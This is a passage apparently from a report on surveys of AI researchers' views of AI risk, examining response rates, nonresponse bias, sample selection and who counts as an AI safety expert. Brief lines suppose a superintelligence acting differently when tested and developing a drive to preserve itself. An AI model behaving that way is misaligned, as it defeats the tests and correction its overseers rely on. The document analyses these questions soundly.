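O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group of researchers. They took author names from the AI sections of arXiv, a website where researchers in companies and universities post papers before peer review, and invited a random selection of 99,516 authors between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed worked in at least 92 countries, a quarter of them in the United States. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had doctorates. Some were social scientists who study AI, many of whom ESPAI would have missed because of the venues it sampled.

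The team's most quoted finding is that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% think the risks are greater. Tech Brew (2025) broke the 87% down into the 54% of researchers, a modest majority, who saw more benefits than risks and the 33% who considered them roughly equal. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 57% of the public thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater.

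A researcher who sees benefits and risks as balanced may think both are small or both are enormous. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which Bao and colleagues tried to separate these attitudes. The largest group, at 40.9%, perceived both high risks and high benefits, and only 20.6% were simply positive. Many of the 87% may therefore be more worried about AI than the figure suggests. The question also covered AI as a whole, so a scientist could reasonably answer that medical imaging and translation do more good than harm, and still expect superintelligence to be dangerous.

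In response to an open-ended question, 3,718 researchers described their single greatest worry. Team members sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), compared with 3% for existential risk.

With so many categories, none could be very large, and the most common worry was only three or four times as frequent as existential risk. A separate category for alignment and control accounted for 4.0%. Someone interested in the Statement's word "controllably" might reasonably add the two, but the total would be at most about 7%, because the same answer could belong to both. Even by that count, few AI researchers in the summer of 2024 worried most about losing control of AI or about human extinction.

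O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. The answers don't support a conclusion that strong, because a respondent who wrote "fake news" gave no opinion on whether superintelligence was possible. Tech Brew pointed out that the survey was done before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Respondents' worries may have changed since then.

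### Why 3% and 5% do not contradict each other

The UCL figure is a share of people and the ESPAI figure is a probability, so neither can be worked out from the other. If 100 researchers all believed that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is certain to spread misinformation, they would all give 5% as the probability of extinction, but they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry, and existential risk would score zero. If instead three of the 100 expected extinction with 90% probability and the rest considered it impossible, existential risk would be the top worry of 3%, and the median probability would be zero.

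ESPAI's 5% is the median respondent's estimate of the probability of extinction, not the share of researchers who expect it. The UCL result is about researchers' priorities, so it does not mean that 97% of them dismiss the danger. The title of the Responsible AI UK article encourages this second misreading by presenting an answer about priorities as an answer about whether researchers are concerned at all.

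ESPAI also included a question similar to UCL's. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian control. Scenarios in which an AI system with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe or becomes very powerful attracted less concern, although more than 30% of respondents considered each of the eleven harms worthy of substantial or extreme concern. ESPAI's respondents thus ranked everyday and political harms first, much as UCL's did, while the same sample gave the median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome.

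The UCL team chose not to ask respondents for a probability, so we don't know what they would have given. The two samples also differ in ways that might affect opinion. But the published figures are compatible with the two groups holding similar views, and their agreement about misinformation is some evidence that they do.

### Whether to ask for probabilities

The UCL team's choice was deliberate. O'Donovan and colleagues object that probabilities hide uncertainty and diversity, and that ESPAI's questions leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They also point out that ESPAI's organisers belong to a group focused on existential risk. The Responsible AI UK article adds that researchers' views are valuable as insight into how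 the people nearest the technology perceive its risks, not as predictions.

Katja Grace answered such objections in the AI Impacts FAQ, which she wrote before the UCL paper of March 2026. She agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable and should prompt more careful analysis instead of serving as exact numbers, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which would have given the public good reason to feel reassured if it were true. Even rough guesses were enough to refute that claim. Second, she argues that governments implicitly guess the size of a technology's benefits and harms whenever they decide whether to rush it or regulate it carefully. She would prefer the stated guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of a few officials.

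The complaint about hidden diversity is a fair criticism of the headline median but a less convincing one of the question, because individual probabilities show a great deal about disagreement. Grace and colleagues plotted 800 of their respondents' answers side by side, and these ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. Asking respondents for their one greatest worry also hides diversity, because it leaves out their other worries and doesn't distinguish a mild worry from a desperate one.

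O'Donovan and colleagues have a stronger case about the range of answers a questionnaire permits. In their open question, 5.4% of respondents worried most that non-experts misunderstand AI and 5.1% worried most about hype. Each worry was more common than existential risk. Neither was among ESPAI's eleven scenarios, and only 115 ESPAI respondents used the option to add their own. Researchers who think the public debate is overblown can easily say so in a blank text box, but when asked for a probability, they have to put a number on a scenario they may consider a distraction.

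An authority that wanted to know about consensus would find it useful to ask experts for both probabilities and open answers. A probability indicates how much danger an expert sees, and an open answer can reveal that the expert rejects the terms of the question. If many experts rejected them, even a large percentage in favour of "it is safe" would be hard to interpret.

### Earlier and smaller surveys

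Another survey of AI researchers found a lower median than ESPAI's 5%. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave a 20% chance to extremely good outcomes from HLMI and 2% to extremely bad ones. ESPAI found 5% for extremely bad outcomes both before and after, so the lower figure probably reflects differences between the surveys more than a temporary rise in optimism. When most answers are small round numbers, a modest change in who answers can move the median from 5% to 2%.

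In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme phrase than "all-out nuclear war", so the researchers thought that 36% understated the number who were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. According to IFLScience, 73% agreed that automation could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

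"Plausible" can cover almost any probability. Two respondents who both put the chance at 1% might answer differently because only one of them considers 1% high enough to be plausible. The 36% figure is the share of respondents who accepted a proposition, which is the kind of result a study would need to certify a consensus, but the proposition is too vague to show how much danger they saw.

The organisers of the 2025 AAAI survey instead sought researchers' views on matters that the field felt were poorly represented in public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This is a larger majority than ESPAI found on most of its forecasts. But it concerns how a powerful system might be built, not whether it would be safe, and opinions about what current methods can achieve may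 soon be out of date.

### Where researchers agree

Large majorities of surveyed researchers rarely agree on what advanced AI will be like. ESPAI respondents in 2023 judged how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits that matter for safety, including whether people could trust a system to explain its actions accurately. No more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait. Respondents agreed somewhat more about the near future, with about 61% thinking it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

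Researchers were also divided on the speed of development. A 2023 survey asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the two results would show a trend only if the questions and samples were alike. A preference for slowing "frontier" systems also differs from a preference for slower progress overall.

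Safety research has much broader support. In 2023, 70% of ESPAI respondents said that society should give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The organisers defined safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than making systems more capable. Showing half the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems, made no difference to the results.

Researchers can agree on the need for more safety research more easily than they can agree about outcomes, because they can want that research for very different reasons. One may expect a catastrophe, another may mainly want to prevent biased hiring software, and a third may think the risk is small but easy to reduce. In another ESPAI question, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently think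 that the public is worried about the wrong things and that the field should still do more about safety.

The same respondents agreed less about which research to do. Stuart Russell describes the problem of machines that do what people ask for and not what they want, and 54% considered it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

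The 70% is weak evidence against a consensus that superintelligence will be safe, since people who believed the main problems were solved would have less reason to want more work on them. But it would be a poor measure of progress towards such a consensus, because respondents compare the priority they want safety research to have with the priority it already has. The figure could fall after a large increase in funding even if nobody had become more confident that superintelligence will be safe.

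Researchers would also have to agree about which safety methods work, and these surveys contain little evidence on that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods are most promising against each one. It expects that the answers today would often conflict and produce no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

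## Who is invited and who answers

The percentages in these surveys describe the people who answered. To estimate what AI researchers in general believe, an analyst also has to consider who was not invited and how those who did not respond would have answered.

### Where the names come from

Organisers build their sampling frames from publications and membership lists. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published at six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Anyone can look up who published at those venues, and the organisers could not pick individual experts whose views they liked. But the frame excluded researchers who published nothing there in 2022, including company staff whose employers keep their work secret and specialists who publish elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging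 Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics.

O'Donovan and colleagues used a broader source, the 165,226 authors they identified in four sections of arXiv (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language). This still leaves out company staff who never post papers and many social scientists, who often publish only in their own journals or use arXiv's separate section on computers and society. The questionnaire was only in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 11% worked in the United Kingdom, where the organisers are based, and 8% in China, which produces a large share of the world's AI research.

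A professional society can survey its own members, as the AAAI did, but this leaves out researchers who never joined. Some organisers have no membership list and recruit through conferences and acquaintances. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited attendees of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's events and people in the research team's professional networks. It acknowledges that it reached too few industry researchers and too few people outside Western countries. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, received 53 responses despite extensive outreach. Some recipients may have forwarded the questionnaire to colleagues. If so, the number of people who received it is unknown, and a response rate can't be calculated.

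### What counts as a response

Even with a fixed list of invitees, the response rate depends on what the organisers count as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which came from 4.3% of the people invited.

| | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
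|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Completed it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |

ESPAI's published response rate of 15% is calculated in yet another way. It divides the 2,778 people who answered at least one question by the 18,459 addresses left after the organisers removed 1,607 that bounced or failed. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts compares this 15% with a rate of 4% for the UCL survey, which makes ESPAI's rate look almost four times as high. It is about two and a half times as high if both rates are calculated as completed questionnaires divided by emails sent. Payment probably explains part of the remaining difference, since ESPAI offered respondents $50 and UCL offered nothing.

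Low response rates are normal in these surveys. Bao and colleagues got 8% from AI scientists, and Michael and colleagues got about 5% from the computational linguists they wanted to reach. Zhang and colleagues got 20% in 2019. Field could only estimate a rate of about 10%, because some participants had not learned of the survey by email. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. ESPAI did well by that standard, but at least five in six of the researchers it contacted did not respond.

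### Worst-case bounds

A simple calculation shows how much those missing answers could matter. Let r be the share of invited people who answer and p the share of those who agree with some statement. The respondents who agree then make up rp of everyone invited. If none of the nonrespondents would have agreed, total agreement is just rp. If all of them would have agreed, it is rp plus the whole of the missing share, 1 − r. The true figure must therefore satisfy

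rp ≤ agreement among all invited ≤ rp + (1 − r).

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies these bounds to election polls. The width of the interval is 1 − r, the share of people who do not answer, no matter how many people the pollster contacts. The table shows the bounds when 90% of respondents to a certifying question agree that superintelligence would be safe.

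| Response rate | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 3.9% | 99.6% |
| 15% | 13.5% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 27% | 97% |
| 55.6% | 50% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% |

ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, so if 90% of respondents agree on a claim, the share of all invitees who agree could be anywhere from 13.5% to 98.5%. With the same agreement among respondents, the organisers would need a response rate above 55.6% to guarantee that a majority of invitees agree. An authority that required 90% agreement among all invitees would need a response rate of at least 90%, and at exactly 90% every respondent would have to agree.

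The same bounds are much more useful for refuting near-unanimity, which a survey with a low response rate cannot establish without further assumptions. In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI a probability of at least 5%. The response rate was 15%, so at least 8.7% of the researchers invited held that view, whatever the others thought. This rules out the possibility that 95% of these researchers put the risk below 5% in 2023. Similarly, if a certifying survey went to 18,459 people and the standard was 95% agreement, 923 sincere dissenters would be enough to show that the field had not met it.

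Pollsters usually publish only the margin of sampling error, which reflects the chance involved in drawing a random sample. Dominitz and Manski propose a total margin of error that also accounts for people who did not respond. Their example is a presidential poll from the summer of 2024, in which the New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin was 2.8 percentage points. If the pollster knows nothing about the nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski's formula gives a total margin of about 49 points. They also show that such a pollster would do better to report the midpoint of the range of possible values than the respondents' figure. For the imaginary survey with 90% agreement and a 15% response rate, the midpoint is 56%, with a total margin of more than 42 points either way.

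### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

The worst case is usually far too pessimistic. Election polls with tiny response rates often miss the result by a few points, and hardly ever by 49. Dominitz and Manski therefore also consider pollsters who can put some limit on nonrespondents' opinions. If agreement among nonrespondents differs from agreement among respondents by at most d, agreement among everyone invited must lie within (1 − r)d of the respondents' figure. For the imaginary survey, a limit of 10 points gives a range of 81.5% to 98.5%, and a limit of 30 points lowers the bottom of the range to 64.5%.

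Nonresponse threatens some conclusions more than others. If 90% of respondents agree with a statement, a majority of everyone invited also agrees unless agreement among nonrespondents is below about 43%, which would be a very large gap. The ESPAI result is less secure. In that survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, a gap of about nine points, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%.

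High thresholds are just as sensitive to who responds. If an authority required 90% agreement and 95% of respondents agreed, the field as a whole would miss the threshold if its level of agreement were about six points lower. Early and late respondents to the survey by Vickers and colleagues differed by about that much even on the cause of COVID-19.

Many researchers make a stronger assumption, which yields a single estimate instead of a range. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is a recent example. The research team knew the field, publication rate, citations, career length and earlier AI use of everyone it had contacted, including those who never replied. It gave more weight to respondents from groups that seldom reply, so that the weighted sample matched the full list. This removes the bias if people who are alike in all these respects hold the same opinions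 on average whether or not they reply, an assumption known as "missing at random". The assumption fails if, among professors with the same field and citation count, those who think superintelligence is a silly topic delete the email and those who think it is urgent answer. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work by Manski and Joel Horowitz showing that ordinary weighting can even increase the bias when the analyst knows nothing about why people do not respond.

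Organisers can test for this kind of bias by varying the payment at random. If a larger payment brings in extra people whose opinions differ, willingness to answer is related to opinion. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tried this with a labour market survey that they could link to administrative records for the whole population. The records showed large differences between participants and nonparticipants that the survey data alone would not have shown. Their method used the random payments to produce bounds that were narrower and closer to the truth than those from other methods. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a correction that uses only data from respondents and needs no special experiment.

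ESPAI came close to running such a test. In 2023 the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. This was a sensible way to raise the response rate, but it ended the comparison after a few days. Grace now suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

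### The critics and ESPAI's checks

ESPAI's critics suspect that opinions about AI risk affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined after reading the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he had taken part and later regretted it because he thought the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction". Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her to ask for more work. She suspects that such surveys attract people with less email to deal with, who tend to be junior, and people keen to have their voices heard.

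Müller and Bostrom met the same problem a decade earlier. When they sent out their questionnaire, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, replied that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that they then chose 28 nonrespondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Two of the three expected human-level machines earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third's estimate fell between the mean and the median. These replies show no sign of hidden scepticism, but the other 25 people had now failed to answer twice and may well have been the most sceptical.

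Grace and colleagues designed ESPAI so that people's opinions would have little influence on who took part. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could find out more. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on responses, although she doesn't consider this a careful experiment. The payment and at least four reminders were meant to bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reused both the list and the approach, recruiting 582 AI researchers from ESPAI's 2023 frame with an invitation that didn't reveal that the survey was about whether AI could have experiences.

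In 2023, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. AI Impacts argues that if questions about extinction put off sceptics, many would have quit on reaching them. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the second question about extinction, the medians would still be 5%. This rules out a large bias from people dropping out partway, but someone can complete a questionnaire and still reject its premises, as van Erven's regrets show.

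A larger group, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts considers the possible bias small. But if all 492 would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share at or above 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, just short of a majority. That assumption is extreme, since many of them were probably just busy.

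The organisers also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The proportion of people in industry was 61% as high among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the proportion of women was 66% as high. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences bias the results only if the groups also differ in opinion. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome. Those who had studied in Asia gave 10%, so including more of them would probably have made the results slightly more pessimistic. Women expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample.

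Mitchell was therefore right that senior people answer less often, but this seems to have made little difference to the results. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, almost the same as in the whole sample. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. All these comparisons depend on the senior or industry researchers who answered being typical of those who did not.

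Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them only "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole sample. This is perhaps the best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the overall median, because people who have barely considered the issue are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a view about it.

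The check is less informative about absent sceptics. Dreyfus had thought about AI for decades, and leaving out the enthusiasts does not add the missing views of people like him. In 2024 the organisers invited nonrespondents to explain why they had declined, and 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace takes this as a hint that something like 10% of nonrespondents might have similar motives, though she thinks that is unlikely.

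A rough calculation supports her conclusion that the effect would be small. Suppose that 10% of the nonrespondents in 2023 declined on principle and would all have given a probability below 5%, and that the rest resembled the respondents. The share at or above 5% would then drop from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change. The share would fall below half only if more than about 16% of nonrespondents had declined on principle. ESPAI's checks therefore make it likely, though not certain, that the median researcher on its list saw at least a 5% risk in 2023. The checks are far too imprecise to establish whether agreement meets a threshold of 90% or 95%.

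### Why a larger sample does not help

Organisers often respond to doubts about a survey by inviting more people. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that shows why this may not work. The error of a sample average, meaning its distance from the average of the whole population, is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

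Here f is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, meaning the correlation across the whole population between holding the opinion and answering the survey. If the sample is random and everyone invited replies, ρ is close to zero, and it gets closer as the population grows. When people choose whether to reply, ρ need not be close to zero, even in a large population.

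Suppose the 18,459 researchers with working addresses were evenly split on a question, and 16.8% of one side answered but only 13.3% of the other. The difference is too small to notice, and ρ, the correlation between holding a view and answering, is only 0.05. Yet the survey would report 56% instead of 50% for the side that answered more often. The usual margin of error for 2,778 respondents is about two points, so the published interval would exclude the true figure. The survey would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 71 people.

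If the organisers then invited ten times as many researchers and the two sides answered at the same rates, the result would still be 56%, but the margin of error would be 0.6 points. The larger sample would make the survey look more precise without reducing its bias, which is why Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". His example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference, with a ρ of about −0.005. With a ρ of that size, the responses of 2.3 million voters, about 1% of the electorate, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

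Other researchers applied Meng's formula to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States and found that two very large surveys were more biased than a smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to this line of work, objects that the formula covers only bias in who enters the sample and does not help to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The point about trends supports using ESPAI to track them, because if the same kinds of people fail to respond each time, much of the bias cancels when the organisers compare rounds. The expected date of human-level AI moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and this change may therefore be more reliable than the date itself. A question meant to certify consensus would depend on the level of agreement, where the bias does not cancel.

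Meng also explains that nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample answered. He could calculate it for 2016 because the election revealed the true result. Surveys of AI researchers have no such result to compare against, since nobody will ever count the opinions of the whole field.

### If the answers decided policy

ESPAI's checks work partly because little depends on the survey's result. An authority that used a survey to decide whether to lift a prohibition could hardly describe the topic as "the future of AI progress". It should tell respondents honestly what their answers were for, and they would find out anyway. People with strong views would then know what they were joining or avoiding. A $50 payment would also do less to balance the sample, because it would be trivial beside a researcher's career or fear of a catastrophe. Randomly varying the payment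 would still be worth trying, but the test would reveal little if money changed few people's decisions to take part.

A high completion rate would be even less reassuring than it is now, because people on both sides would have a strong reason to finish the survey. The organisers could still compare the jobs and citations of respondents and nonrespondents, but the comparison would matter less if people took part because of their opinions. The answers of people who had barely thought about the issue are a useful check in ESPAI because those people had little reason to push a view. But few researchers would be so detached from a vote on superintelligence, and an authority would not want to certify its safety based on the answers of those who were.

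Higher stakes might also raise the response rate, which could help more than any of the checks. If 70% of those invited answered and 90% of them agreed, at least 63% of the whole list would agree, even if everyone who didn't answer disagreed. The authority could also count every missing answer as a failure to agree, which amounts to using this lower bound. That rule would protect against a false consensus, but opponents could block certification by not answering, and busy people would do so by accident.

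The authority could also use a much shorter list, for example by naming 300 specialists and following up with each of them until 95% had answered. If 95% of those who answered agreed, then between 90.3% and 95.3% of all 300 would agree, whatever the missing 15 people thought. Nonresponse would hardly matter, but the result would depend heavily on how the authority chose the 300.

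## Who counts as an expert on AI safety

An authority naming 300 specialists would need a rule for deciding who qualifies, and existing studies use very different rules. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and accepted those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required two years of work on AI risk or three substantive works on the subject, and 84% of its panellists had both. *Studying People to Study AI* admitted anyone who described their own research as relevant to AI safety and ethics, to include independent researchers and governance practitioners who may never publish. A computer-vision researcher who had never studied catastrophic risk could have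 joined the conference sample but not the Delphi panel.

### Five kinds of expert

Researchers who build AI systems have an obvious claim to expertise. They know how developers train models and how models fail, and they could often tell that a proposed safety method would not work in practice. There are also many of them, so an authority could sample them at random instead of picking individuals. But most of them know only one branch of AI well. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, compares them to software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

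Safety specialists directly study whether people can align and control AI systems more capable than humans. They know the proposed methods and the objections to each. Their critics say that the field attracts people who are already worried, and that specialists have no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else.

Risk analysts in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long experience deciding whether the evidence is good enough to put a dangerous system into use, a decision few AI researchers have had to make. However, the analysts' methods rely on records of past failures and on parts that behave the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A superintelligence would have no such record, and it might behave differently during a test.

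Social scientists can judge whether companies would follow their own safety procedures under commercial pressure. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires developers to build superintelligence safely, so whether they follow their procedures matters as much as whether the procedures work. A sociologist usually can't tell whether a technical method is sound, though, and would have to rely on the engineers' judgment.

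Generalist forecasters have a record of accuracy that anyone can check, and most neither work for AI companies nor campaign against them. But that record comes from questions that resolved within a few years. In forecasting tournaments, their estimates of AI risk have differed widely from those of specialists.

These groups are experts on different parts of the claim that a superintelligence would be safe. An authority could ask each group only about the part it knows. Builders would judge whether a method works on current systems, safety specialists whether it would still work on a superintelligence, risk analysts whether the tests were strong enough, and social scientists whether the company would keep its promises. But if each group thought its part was 90% likely to hold, and the four parts were independent, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%, even though each answer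 was reassuring on its own.

### What builders and safety specialists know

Field tried to find out why experts disagree by measuring how much they knew about safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. He took most of the names from papers at the NeurIPS conference and added about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had been fellows of ERA, the Cambridge programme that also funded the study.

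Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. In his abstract, Field describes this group as the people who had "heard of" it, but his detailed results show that others also knew the term or a little about the idea. Still, 63% of participants, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of it or knew only the name. Safety researchers knew less than other participants about some standard tools of machine learning.

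About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Despite this apparent consensus, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to keep it in mind.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that it will have no goals of its own, that its makers can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The averages below run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

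| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

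The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Part of the disagreement is about how far current methods can go rather than about danger itself. Progress since the survey is direct evidence on that question, so the gap may have narrowed.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinion. If ignorance were the main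 cause of scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have changed opinions at least a little, but a few minutes' reading is a weak intervention and only 87 participants got past this stage.

### People who enter the field because they are worried

People who consider superintelligence dangerous have more reason to work on making it safe than people who consider it harmless, so safety specialists would be more worried than other researchers even if their studies had taught them nothing. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them only a little. Grace and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether thinking about the subject made respondents more concerned or the reverse.

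The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) provides a little evidence that is less open to this objection. About 40% of the students agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. Students take such classes for many reasons, most of them unrelated to extinction. But students who expect AI to become very powerful may be more likely both to study it and to agree with the statement.

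Selection was much stronger at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, a small gathering of people who work on existential risk. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median in ESPAI. Unlike ESPAI's question, the Summit's was not limited to AI as a cause, but this is unlikely to explain why nobody gave a lower figure. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Even so, people who thought the risk negligible would have had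 little reason to attend.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an example of a survey whose respondents selected themselves and made no claim to expertise. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of these, 89 answered questions both before and after the talk, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. They chose a range of probabilities in answer to an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it.

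The Harvard study also recorded how responses to the arguments varied with prior knowledge. Of the 15 attendees who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who rated themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts may have already heard Soares's arguments, or they may have seen weaknesses that newcomers missed. The groups were tiny, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Still, an authority that briefed its panellists before polling them should expect the briefing to affect the least informed panellists most.

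Researchers who build AI are also a self-selected group. Someone who thought the work had a fair chance of causing human extinction might well refuse to do it, and the Harvard study mentions this as a possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers. Neither group's average is therefore a neutral baseline for measuring the other's bias.

Selection makes safety specialists' agreement about danger weaker evidence, because the field would be full of worried people whether or not the worry was justified. It does not show that they are wrong, since some may have joined the field because they examined the arguments early and judged them correctly. When specialists are asked to certify that a system is safe, the same selection makes their approval more valuable. If most of the people who had entered the field out of fear came to believe that a superintelligence would be safe, their initial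 views could not explain that conclusion.

### Near-unanimity in a chosen panel

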